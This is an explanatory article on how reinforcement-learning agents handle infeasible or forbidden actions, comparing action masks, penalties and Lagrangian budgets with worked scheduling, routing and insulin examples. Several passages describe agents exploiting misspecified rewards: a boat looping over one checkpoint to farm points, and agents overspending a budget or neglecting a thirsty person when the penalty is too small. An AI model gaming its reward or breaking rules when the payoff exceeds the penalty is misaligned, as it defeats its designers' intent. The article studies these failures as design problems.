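# Masking, Penalising or Allowing Infeasible Actions: What Reinforcement-Learning Agents Learn under Hard Constraints

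## Infeasible actions and three ways to treat them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial. It acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that score well. In many practical problems, some actions are impossible or forbidden at a given moment. For example, a game character cannot buy an item without gold or walk through a wall. Designers treat such infeasible actions in three main ways. They remove the actions before the agent chooses (masking), lower the agent's score for trying them (penalising), or leave them available and let the environment respond (unrestricted training).

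### A dispatcher with seven actions

A dispatcher that assigns computing jobs to servers is a convenient example because researchers have built several. In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026) trained one for roadside computers (MEC stands for multi-access edge computing). Vehicles on a highway request processing, and a central program either sends each request to a host with limited processor, memory and disk capacity or drops it.

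In a smaller version, three servers, A, B and C, take jobs from a queue with two slots. A has two free processor cores, B has six and C has eight. The job in slot 1 needs four cores and contains patient records, which a rule keeps off server C. Slot 2 is empty.

The *state* is what the dispatcher observes at a given moment (free cores, waiting jobs, their labels). Its *actions* are the six pairings of a slot with a server, plus waiting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Resource Multi-Machine Job Scheduling* (2017) lists actions in the same form, with m × q + 1 entries for m machines and q queue slots. The *reward* might be +1 whenever a job finishes. Later rewards count for less because the agent multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99,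 in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onward. Value can differ from immediate reward, since a job that fills B today may leave no room for a job with a higher reward tomorrow.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Usually it is a neural network, which puts out one raw score per action, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose training has so far favoured server A:

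| Action | Logit | Probability | Status in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 to A | 2 | 49% | too few free cores |
| Slot 1 to B | 1 | 18% | feasible |
| Slot 1 to C | 0 | 6.6% | room enough, but against the rule |
| Slot 2 to A, B or C | 0 each | 6.6% each | no job in slot 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 6.6% | feasible |

The *feasible set* here has two members, and the policy picks something outside it about three times in four.

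Two families of learning method recur in experiments on this subject. One is policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy network directly so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. A widely used example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO trains on the same batch of experience several times, and to keep the policy from changing too abruptly, it stops rewarding changes in an action's probability beyond a set ratio. If that limit is 20%, raising the probability of a successful action from 10% to 12% improves the training objective, but raising it further in the same round does not improve it any more.

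Value-based methods learn a value for each action and derive the policy from those values. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the action with the highest estimate from then on. After every step it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random to keep exploring. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presents the deep Q-network (DQN), which computes these estimates with a neural network trained on random samples of stored experience. A mask can work with both families, but in Q-learning it must restrict both the choice of action and the maximum in the formula, where an overestimated infeasible action would otherwise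 inflate the target.

Designers keep infeasible actions on the list mostly so that the list has the same format in every state. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains that one game state may allow five actions and another seven, so designers pool the actions of all states into a single fixed list. For the video game Dota 2, that list has 1,837,080 entries. A fixed list also suits graphics processors, which are fast when they apply one operation across a full table of states and actions but lose that advantage when the rows vary in length.

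### What makes an action infeasible

Sending slot 2 anywhere is meaningless because slot 2 is empty. Sending the patient job to A would require more cores than A has. Sending it to C would work, but the rule forbids it. Papers often call all three kinds of action "invalid", but they behave differently in training.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating them. It defines an action as valid when it is both applicable, meaning its preconditions hold, and safe, meaning it neither ends in catastrophe nor breaks a hard constraint. Empty slots and full servers fail the first condition, and server C fails the second. The paper also distinguishes validity from quality. Sending a job to a slow server may be a poor decision, but it is feasible, and the agent has to learn its drawbacks from experience.

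Their analysis also assumes that an infeasible action is always strictly worse than some feasible alternative. This is hard to dispute for an empty slot but less certain for a forbidden action. Server C has the most free cores, so the patient job might finish soonest there, and a reward that counts only finished jobs would then favour breaking the rule. If a forbidden action can be carried out and increases the reward, the designer has to build the rule into training through a mask, a penalty or some other signal.

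Resource limits are also not clear-cut, because whether an action is feasible depends on how the system interprets it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Resource Multi-Machine Job Scheduling* places a job at the first possible time step on the machine. *Energy-aware Scheduling of Jobs in Heterogeneous Cluster Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) checks whether a job fits over a window of coming time steps, using average estimates of how long the running jobs will last. According to *Deep Back-Filling* (2024), some schedulers accept a job that does not fit and wait until enough others have finished. In such a system, "slot 1 to A" is a reservation, and whether it is a good one depends on the reward.

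### What happens when the agent tries one

An environment can respond to an infeasible action in four ways, and the choice affects the agent's experience as much as any penalty does.

The environment can reject an infeasible action and leave the state unchanged. Sayegh and colleagues do this in one of their two training set-ups. The agent receives a penalty, the episode (one complete run of the task) continues, and the agent faces the same decision again from the same network state.

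The environment can end the episode when the agent takes an infeasible action. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, model this with a "cemetery" state, which the agent enters after any infeasible action and in which it earns nothing more. How severe this is depends on what the agent could still have gained. If rewards are positive, the agent forfeits the rest of them. If every step brings a negative reward, as in tasks that score an agent by its expenses, the agent may do better by ending the episode early, in which case the designer has accidentally made the infeasible action attractive.

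The environment can also carry out the action and let the harm occur. For example, the patient records go to server C, or a coolant setting lets a chemical reactor exceed its maximum temperature. This is acceptable in a simulator but usually not in a real plant.

Finally, the environment can substitute another action, which is called an override. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine industrial planning environments, several of which use overrides. In the power station environment, the agent decides which generators run and how much each produces. If an action would switch a generator off before its minimum running time is up, the environment corrects the action and records a cost for the violation. The factory environment trims or cancels batches that lack materials or equipment.

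In real systems, these categories overlap. In both cluster schedulers that number their actions by slot and machine, an infeasible choice has the same effect as waiting, so time advances, running jobs progress, and the agent acts again. One can describe this as rejecting the action while time advances or as overriding it with the waiting action. *Deep Back-Filling* has a similar rule, but adds a negative reward and skips ahead to the next job arrival or completion.

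### Masking, penalising and leaving the list alone

To mask the dispatcher's actions, the designer writes a test that marks each of the seven as feasible or not. Just before the softmax, the program replaces the logit of every infeasible action with a huge negative number; Huang and Ontañón give −100,000,000 as an example. In the state above, the probability of "slot 1 to B" rises from 18% to 73%, waiting gets the remaining 27%, and the other five actions drop to zero. The learning update for that state also leaves out those five actions, because their replaced logits no longer depend on the network.

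Masking therefore requires testing the feasibility of every action in the list at every step, both in training and, if the mask is kept, in use. An *exact mask* is computed from the true constraint, so it is always correct; many papers call it an oracle mask. For the dispatcher, the test takes a few numerical comparisons. In other problems, it can require more computation than any other part. Reboul and colleagues give the example of building design, where each action refines a plan and checking whether the refined plan still meets the requirements takes extensive simulation. The mask's designer must also ensure that at least one action is always available, which is one use of a "wait" or "drop" action.

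Penalising leaves all seven probabilities in place and lowers the reward after an infeasible attempt. This takes less information than a mask, because the environment has to judge only the action that the agent tried. However, someone must choose the size of the penalty, and Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, warn that suitable penalty coefficients can be difficult to find. *VAM* (2026), a study that uses chess to test masks written out in words, explains that under a finite penalty an infeasible action still has a definite value, so the agent can weigh the penalty against the action's benefits. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives such actions zero probability, which a mask does from the first step.

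Unrestricted training requires the designer to supply only the environment. Huang and Ontañón treat it as the low end of the penalty scale, where the penalty is zero. An infeasible action can still reduce the agent's expected return. Suppose the environment rejects an action, leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. The attempt uses up one step, so a state worth V is now worth γV. With γ = 0.99 and V = 50, the agent loses half a point. If the episode had ended instead, it would have lost all 50. If the patient job had run on server C, it might have lost nothing.

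The term "unmasked" is ambiguous in this literature. Sayegh and colleagues, like others, use it for their penalised agent, but it can equally describe an agent trained with no penalty. These agents have different incentives, so evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

### At every step or only on average

The rule about patient records is a *hard constraint*, meaning it must hold at every step of every run. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning deals with weaker constraints, and its standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. This adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget, to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent seeks the highest expected reward among policies whose expected total costs stay within their budgets.

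That definition limits only the expected cost. Suppose each misplaced patient file costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per run. A dispatcher that misplaces one file in every tenth run satisfies the constraint exactly, but it is useless to a hospital. Bloor and colleagues call this statistical safety, as opposed to hard safety, and note that the framework does not prohibit individual violations. They also ask when the constraint has to hold. An agent may be safe once trained but have broken the rule thousands of times during training, which matters if it learned on real equipment.

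*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven versions of the constraint. At the strict end, the cost at each step must stay below its threshold with probability 1. Chance constraints fall between that and the average version, requiring an entire run to stay safe with, say, 99% probability. The average and strict versions are equivalent if costs are never negative and the budget is exactly zero, because any violation would then raise the average above zero. A learning algorithm that meets its budget only approximately may still allow violations.

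A penalty and a cost budget both attach a number to a violation. A penalty is part of the reward, so enough profit can outweigh it, whereas a constrained process tracks violation costs separately. Ramanujam and colleagues built their environments around separate cost signals for this reason, after finding that earlier operations-research benchmarks typically included violations in the reward. An exact mask enforces a hard constraint directly if the current state and action are enough to determine whether the constraint will hold. If the harm appears several steps later, the mask's test has to cover those steps too.

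### Where the approaches part

If we train three dispatchers on the same stream of jobs, one under each treatment, the most obvious difference is how fast they learn, which is also the usual argument for masks. At the start, when all seven actions in the state above are equally probable, the penalised and unrestricted dispatchers pick an infeasible action five times in seven, while the masked one always picks a feasible action.

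The agents may learn different things about the constraint. The penalised dispatcher has reason to learn how refusals relate to free cores, but the masked one can earn its reward without learning this, because the mask removes infeasible actions. This difference could matter after a *feasible-set shift*, when the set of feasible actions changes after training, for example because B loses half its cores.

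The treatments may also produce policies that differ in *caution*, meaning how far a policy stays from the limit and how much reward it gives up to do so. A masked dispatcher can fill a server to the last core without risking a penalty, while one that has been penalised for overfilling may leave some cores idle.

The feasibility test itself can also be wrong. If a mask wrongly excludes B, the agent never learns that B would have worked, and if it wrongly admits C, it lets patient records through. A mistaken penalty distorts the reward, but the agent can still try the action and observe the result.

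## The case for masking

People who favour masks argue that an agent should not have to learn what the designer already knows. If a server has two free cores and a job needs four, the scheduling software can compare the two numbers and tell that the job won't fit. An agent that has to discover this through failed attempts wastes part of its training. Zabounidis and colleagues make this argument with dungeon games, in which a character can descend only while standing on a staircase. The game program tracks the character's position, so it can compute exactly whether "descend" is available, even if the agent sees only pixels.

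Masking can also keep the trained system from producing infeasible solutions. In vehicle routing, a network often builds a delivery route one stop at a time. *SEAFormer* (2026), one such system, masks stops that would break a resource limit. The paper contrasts this with earlier solvers that penalised violations during training, which can still produce infeasible routes that the user then has to repair. This benefit doesn't depend on masks speeding up learning, although they did so greatly in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game. Two dispatchers might earn the same average reward, but only one with an exact mask is guaranteed never to send a job to a full server.

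### What the mask does to the learning update

Huang and Ontañón explain the mechanism with a one-step task. The agent chooses one of four actions, a0 to a3, and receives a reward of 1 whichever it picks. The network gives all four actions the same logit, so softmax assigns each a probability of 0.25.

A basic policy-gradient method multiplies the return by the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. With softmax, the gradient for each logit is 1 − p if its action was chosen and −p otherwise, where p is that action's probability. If four actions are equally likely, the agent picks a0 and the return is 1, the update is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], which raises the logit of a0 and lowers the other three.

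Now suppose a2 is infeasible. After the mask overwrites its logit, softmax gives a0, a1 and a3 a probability of 0.33 each. If the agent picks a0 again, the update is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33].

| | a0 (chosen) | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Update, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, a2 masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
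| Update, a2 masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The derivative with respect to the network's score for a2 is zero because masking replaces that score with a constant, so a slightly higher or lower score would give the same final probabilities.

Huang and Ontañón conclude that the masked update is the exact policy gradient of the masked policy, even though the mask alters the network's choices from outside. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies the update, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either passes a logit through unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The mask can change from state to state without affecting this result, because it depends on the state and not on the parameters.

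Their proof shows that training improves the behaviour of the network and the mask together, but it does not cover the network alone if someone later removes the mask.

A zero gradient also doesn't teach the agent that the action is bad. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which derives the same zero for a factory scheduler, points out that a blocked action can therefore keep a higher logit than a feasible but poor one. When a feasible action turns out worse than expected, the update lowers its logit, but it doesn't directly change the logit of an infeasible action. For the dispatcher, "slot 1 to A" started with the highest logit of the seven actions, and masked training in that state would never directly reduce it. The logit may still change, because the network uses the same parameters in other states, including those where A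 has room.

### Where the mask has to be applied

A mask stops the agent from picking an infeasible action during sampling, but the update should use the masked probabilities too. Sampling from the masked probabilities but updating with the unmasked ones, which Huang and Ontañón call "naive" masking, is a mistake that is easy to overlook.

In the four-action task, all three feasible actions give the same reward, so on average the update should not change the policy. Every entry of the correct update does average to zero over a0, a1 and a3. The naive update instead lowers the logit of a2 by 0.25 on average and raises each of the others by about 0.08. This teaches the network to avoid a2 only because the reward is positive. If every action gave a reward of −1, the naive update would raise the logit of a2.

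With PPO, the mismatch can also upset the limit on how fast the policy changes. PPO divides an action's new probability by the probability it had when the agent chose it. If the program stores the masked probability, 0.33, and later recomputes the unmasked one, 0.25, the ratio is 0.75 before any learning. That reduction already exceeds a 20% limit, so if the action had turned out badly, the update would ignore it. To avoid this, the program has to store each state's mask with the experience and reapply it whenever it recomputes a probability. Huang and Ontañón found that the policy changed far more between updates under naive masking than under any other treatment they tried. The agents still scored well in most of the tests, so a good score does not rule out the fault.

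*Maskable PPO*, a widely available implementation in Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, retrieves the masks automatically during learning, but the user has to pass them in by hand at other times. According to the documentation, the library's ordinary evaluation tools do not evaluate a masked model properly. A user who overlooks this may measure the network without its masks and blame the training for poor results.

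Actions made of several parts are harder to mask. In Huang and Ontañón's game, an order consists of eight choices, including which unit acts, what it does and in which direction. On a 24 × 24 map, listing every combination would take about three billion logits, while listing the options for each choice separately takes only 1,188. They masked the choice of unit and of attack target, but the agent could still combine a valid unit with a direction that made no sense for its order. If the program samples the parts independently, a mask can remove a unit or a direction but not a particular pairing of the two. To exclude a pairing, the program has to sample the parts in sequence and compute each mask from the choices already made.

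In Q-learning, the mask should also be applied to the maximum over next actions. Suppose the current step gives no reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best feasible action in the next state is worth 4. The correct target is 3.6. If the network wrongly values a blocked action at 10 and the maximum includes it, the target becomes 9. Overestimating a feasible action tends to correct itself, because the high estimate leads the agent to try the action and the result lowers the estimate. The mask prevents the agent from ever trying a blocked action, so the error persists and spreads to every state that leads there.

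The problem remains even when all the estimates are accurate. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, give an example with a fork. The upper branch leads to a second choice between an unsafe route worth 3 and a safe one worth 1, and the lower branch leads safely to 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper branch at 3, so the agent takes it. If a mask then blocks the unsafe route at the second choice, the agent gets only 1. If the mask is applied inside the maximum in the Q-learning update, the upper branch is valued at 1, and the agent takes the lower branch for 2.

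### Budgets that hold on every run

Some limits apply to a whole run rather than a single step. Suppose the dispatcher may rent an outside server at most three times a day. Whether "rent" is feasible then depends on how many times the dispatcher has already rented that day, which cannot be worked out from the free cores and waiting jobs. The usual solution is to add the number of rentals left to the state, starting at three and subtracting one after each rental.

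Mguni, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, give a general rule for masking actions under a budget. If b is the remaining budget and L(s, a) is the amount that action a uses in state s, the budget after the action is b − L(s, a). The mask allows an action only if L(s, a) ≤ b. They prove that a controller that always chooses from the allowed actions never has a negative budget, because the budget starts at zero or above and no allowed action uses more than what is left.

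This holds on every run, unlike a limit on expected cost, but the designer has to know an action's cost before the agent takes it. Mguni and colleagues also assume that doing nothing is always possible and has zero cost, so at least one action is always feasible. For Q-learning with a finite table of states and actions, they show that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps sampling every feasible action in every state and the maximum covers only feasible actions. The proof does not extend to the neural networks in their experiments.

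One of those experiments compares the budget mask with a penalty. The agent doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient over 24 hours, with a budget of 40 interventions. The masked agent intervened 40 times. Mguni and colleagues also trained a version that hid the remaining budget from the agent and replaced the mask with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of budget used. That agent intervened 82.6 times on average and kept blood sugar in the target range 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% under the mask, so the limit made control somewhat worse. Each version was trained only once, on one virtual patient.

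The guarantee covers only the budget. Whether the patient's blood sugar drops too low depends on meals and other events that the remaining budget does not capture. For that risk, the researchers added a separate safety check that projects the blood sugar trend half an hour ahead.

### Rules about the past

A remaining budget summarises history in one number, but other rules require more information about the past. A valve may have to stay open for three seconds once opened, or a robot may be allowed to serve each guest only one drink. For such rules, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, give each action a condition on the history so far and make the action available only while that condition is true. They write the conditions in a logic with two operators for time, "in the previous step" and "since".

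They illustrate this with a 100-litre hot water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never be full or empty, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds. They allow "open" when the level is at most 93 litres and the valve, if closed, has been closed for three seconds. The limit is 93 because the level can rise by up to 2 litres a second, so it could reach 99 in the three seconds the valve must stay open.

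To check such a condition on the past, the program only has to remember whether each part of it was true one step ago, so the work per step does not grow as the run gets longer. Varricchione and colleagues add these yes/no values to the agent's state and prove that ordinary reinforcement learning on the enlarged state can find a policy as good as any that obeys the mask.

The drawback is a larger state. The number of extra entries grows in proportion to the length of the conditions, but each entry can double the number of distinct states. Ten extra entries could turn 1,000 states into about a million, although many combinations may never occur. This growth matters more for methods that store a value for every state than for a neural network, which receives only ten more inputs.

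The mask can also use information that the agent lacks. In one experiment, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party but cannot tell children from adults and does not remember whom it has served. The mask tracks both. Varricchione and colleagues compared masking with giving the robot extra reward for following the rules. The rewarded robot broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, whereas the masked robot could not break them.

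In another experiment, a boat earned points for reaching checkpoints in a clockwise direction. An ordinary Q-learning agent moved back and forth over one checkpoint, collecting points without completing laps. The researchers added a mask that allowed each direction of movement only after certain checkpoints, and the agent learned to sail proper laps. The designer knew the intended behaviour and could state it more easily as a rule than as a reward.

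The optimality proof assumes that at least one action is always available, which is easy to violate by accident. The tank's conditions violate this assumption if the controller applies them literally every second. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and the level reaches 95 a second later. "Open" is infeasible because the level is above 93, and "close" is infeasible because the valve has been open for less than three seconds. The designer could fix this by setting the limit at 93 litres for opening the valve and 97 for leaving it open.

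*Shields*, an older technique, derive the permitted actions automatically. The designer specifies how the whole system must behave, and an algorithm works out which actions keep that achievable whatever the environment does. This requires a simplified model of the environment, and the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Varricchione and colleagues show that their masks can express any restriction a shield can, given the same information. But with their method, the designer has to anticipate which actions would later make the required behaviour unachievable.

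### Dead ends

A mask that checks only the present step can allow an action that leaves the agent with poor options later. Suppose our dispatcher, with two free cores on A, six on B and eight on C, receives an ordinary job that needs four. The mask correctly allows both B and C. If the job goes to B, only two cores remain there. The next job is a patient job that also needs four. A and B now have too few free cores and the rule excludes C, so the dispatcher can only wait. If the first job had gone to C, both jobs could have started.

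The mask correctly allowed the first job on B, since that placement broke no rule. The dispatcher has to learn to save B for patient jobs, and it can learn this from reward because states where patient jobs are stuck lead to lower returns. In Q-learning, this again depends on masking the maximum. If the target includes the forbidden placement on C, the patient job never appears stuck, so the agent has no reason to save B.

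A mask can keep an agent within a budget, but the agent still has to learn when to use it. In Mguni and colleagues' insulin experiment, the same mask kept two agents within the same budget. In the run the researchers examined, the simpler agent did nothing for the first 6.25 hours while blood sugar rose to 255 mg/dL, far above the target limit of 180. Their main agent, which decides whether to intervene separately from how much to give, acted from the first step and kept blood sugar below 180. In an inventory task, the researchers also added the time left to the state, because the same remaining budget calls for different decisions early and late in a run.

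In routing, a single choice can make the whole solution infeasible. *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle that must reach each of three customers within a time window. After the first customer, it can still reach either of the other two in time, but one window closes at time 4 and the other at time 6. If the vehicle goes next to the customer whose window closes at 6, it arrives too late for the other, and no later choice can repair the route.

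The ideal mask would allow a stop only if at least one complete route from there meets every constraint. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines the feasible set this way. But computing this set for time windows is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. The argument for simply imposing a known rule is weaker here, because the designer knows the rule but cannot quickly work out which actions comply with it.

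Looking slightly further ahead helps a lot. Bi and colleagues remove a stop if choosing it would make some other customer unreachable in the following step. They combine this with a penalty for late arrivals. The table shows the share of infeasible routes and the total time for solving 10,000 problems:

| Extra steps checked | 50 stops, medium difficulty | Time | 100 stops, hard | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
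| 0 | 76.9% | 13 seconds | 100% | 21 seconds |
| 1 | 4.5% | 15 seconds | 31.5% | 48 seconds |
| 2 | 2.9% | 4.2 minutes | 26.9% | 35 minutes |

One extra step removes most of the failures in the easier set and adds little time. A second step takes far longer and helps much less. On the hard problems, more than a quarter of the routes remain infeasible even after both steps.

Dead ends are less of a problem when the environment lets the agent recover from them. Bi and colleagues note that with several vehicles, another one can leave the depot and serve a customer that the first has missed. When vehicle capacity is the only constraint, a mask is easy to compute but may add little. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, removed the mask from a solver for that problem, and the average excess cost over the reference solution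 rose only from 0.86% to 0.92%.

Li and colleagues let the solver backtrack. It starts with a permissive mask, and when no stops are left to choose from, it returns to the previous step and rules out the choice that led there. They prove that, with unlimited backtracking, every route the solver produces is feasible and it can still find every feasible route. In practice, they cap the number of backtracks and penalise violations during training. On hard problems with 100 stops, their solver produced no infeasible routes and took 18 seconds for the whole set.

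Backtracking works because the route is still a plan. A dispatcher that has started a job on B may be unable to undo it, and insulin cannot be removed once a patient has received it. In such systems, the mask has to exclude feasible actions that would later leave the agent stuck, or the agent has to learn from reward which ones those are.

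## The case for penalties

People who favour penalties argue that the designer may not know enough to test every action in advance. A penalty only requires a person or a sensor to report a violation after it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. An engineer can easily label a collision as a violation. It is much harder to list every combination of speed and distance from which the car can no longer stop in time, because that depends on how the car brakes. A mask would need this list, but an agent penalised for collisions can learn from reward which earlier states lead to them.

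Reboul and colleagues consider penalties a poor way to learn feasibility, but describe them as the current approach when nobody can compute the mask in advance.

Penalties also train the policy itself to avoid violations. In the dispatcher's starting state, masked training never directly lowers the high logit of "slot 1 to A". Without the mask, the agent tries that action with a probability of 49%. If it does and receives −1, the basic policy-gradient update lowers the logit by 0.51 times the learning rate. The network then relies less on an outside program to correct its choices.

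Penalties also have some practical support. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) notes that on real systems, engineers often use controllers trained with failure penalties. It also cites a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods outperformed a specialised constrained algorithm.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose an agent has one unit of budget. A job available now costs one unit and pays 2. With probability 0.5, a second job arrives afterwards, which also costs one unit and pays 5. The agent can overspend, but then it pays a penalty L. Ignoring discounting, it has three sensible plans:

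| Plan | Expected reward | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first job and overspend if the second arrives | 2 + 0.5(5 − L) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Save the unit for the second job | 0.5 × 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Take the first job and refuse the second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best plan is to overspend when L is below 4 and to save when it is above 4. An agent that overspends at L = 2 has therefore learned the task correctly. The designer meant to forbid overspending but only penalised it, and the penalty was too small to make saving the better plan. An exact mask would rule out overspending, so saving would be the best plan at any value of L.

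The threshold follows from comparing the first two plans. Both collect 5 if the second job arrives, so taking the first job adds only its payment of 2 and a 50% chance of the penalty. To outweigh that payment on average, the penalty has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. If the second job were 80% likely to arrive, the threshold would fall to 2.5, because the agent would incur the penalty more often. If both jobs paid ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 40.

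If the probability of the second job is below 0.4, saving the budget for it is worth less than 2, so the best plan within the budget is to take the first job and refuse the second. The agent can then gain by exceeding the budget only once the second job has arrived, and to prevent this the penalty must be greater than the 5 that job pays.

A penalty can also be large enough to keep the agent within budget on its usual plan but too small to do so in other states. At L = 4.5, the agent saves its unit. But if it has already spent the unit, perhaps on an exploratory choice, it will overspend when the second job arrives. Overspending earns 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, while refusing earns nothing. Only a penalty above 5 makes the agent respect the budget from every state.

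### How large a penalty has to be

Massiani and colleagues set this stricter goal, requiring the agent to avoid failure from every state where it still can. They prove that some finite penalty achieves this if rewards are bounded and failure follows within a limited time once it is inevitable. In theory, a penalty larger than necessary also works, and the resulting policy still earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

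Thomas and colleagues derive a simple formula for a sufficient penalty. In their set-up, an agent that commits a violation receives −C at every step from then on. Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest possible rewards per step, and let H be the longest time a violation can take to occur once it is unavoidable. In the best case, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the penalties begin. In the worst case, a safe action earns r_min forever. The safe action is always better if

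C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C only has to exceed about 0.11 per step. If the violation can take 100 steps to occur, C must exceed 1.7. If γ is also lowered to 0.9, C must exceed about 37,600, because discounting over 100 steps almost erases the penalty. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential dependence and conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one.

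The required penalty also depends on the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the target orbit and staying there, a penalty of 1 was enough. They then rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed. This also rewarded it for passing through at speeds that made failure unavoidable, and the required penalty rose to 111. Another reward function, which discouraged high speeds and use of the thruster, required a penalty of 136 because it also discouraged the satellite from being in some safe states.

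Designers rarely know all these quantities, but an agent can estimate some of them. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm updates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. It also learns a model of the environment and trains partly on ten-step sequences generated by that model, so it can learn from some violations without committing them in the environment. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it performed about as well as several other safe-learning methods and committed far fewer violations. *ROSARL* (2023) derives the penalty from the agent's value estimates and proves that the theoretical version minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

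These guarantees describe the best possible policy, which a neural network may not find. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for policies represented by neural networks, and their proof assumes that actions have predictable results. They warn that a very large penalty can harm exploration or cause numerical problems, so the smallest penalty that works is probably best in practice. Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*, discuss infrastructure planning, where researchers have used a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget when training agents to maintain bridges. If the penalty is badly tuned, the finished policy can still overspend, and much of its training goes into plans that exceed the budget.

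### When no fixed penalty is enough

A fixed penalty fails if the rewards at stake can grow without limit. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) shows this in a small simulated world where an agent can either bring water to a thirsty person, for a reward of 3, or continue with its own task and incur a penalty c for neglecting the person. The agent prefers neglect once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c, so a larger penalty raises the threshold but does not remove it. For penalties of 1, 3, 10, 100 and 1,000, Balogh found thresholds of 4, 6, 13, 103 and 1,003.

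Balogh proves that if the value of every action lies between −M and M, a penalty works in all cases exactly when it exceeds 2M. The hardest case is a forbidden action worth M when the best permitted one is worth −M. A dispatcher whose jobs have a maximum price can therefore set a large enough penalty. If customers can offer any amount for urgent processing, the designer has to cap the reward, raise the penalty along with the offers, or forbid the action outright.

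Some training methods prevent a finite penalty from matching a hard constraint exactly, even when rewards are bounded. Many algorithms keep the agent exploring by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. The best policy under this bonus is a softmax over action values, which gives every action some probability unless its value is minus infinity. If a forbidden action is worth 10 less than the best one and the bonus has a weight of 1, the agent still picks it about 45 times for every million times it picks the best. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty exactly reproduces the constrained problem under this bonus. But once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is the same as in the constrained problem. A designer can therefore train the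 agent with random choices, then have it always take its most likely action.

### Letting training set the price

Instead of calculating a penalty in advance, designers can adjust it during training with a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its violation cost. After each round of training, the program compares the measured cost with the budget:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − allowed cost)).

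The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price. It rises while the agent violates the constraint too often and can fall again when the agent becomes cautious.

In the two-job example, suppose the designer allows an average of 0.1 overspends per run. At λ = 0, the agent takes the first job and overspends in half of all runs. With a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.4 per round until it reaches 4, where taking the first job and saving are equally good. If the agent still takes the first job, λ rises to 4.4 and the agent switches to saving. It no longer overspends, so λ falls by 0.1 per round and returns to 4 after four rounds, when the cycle can begin again.

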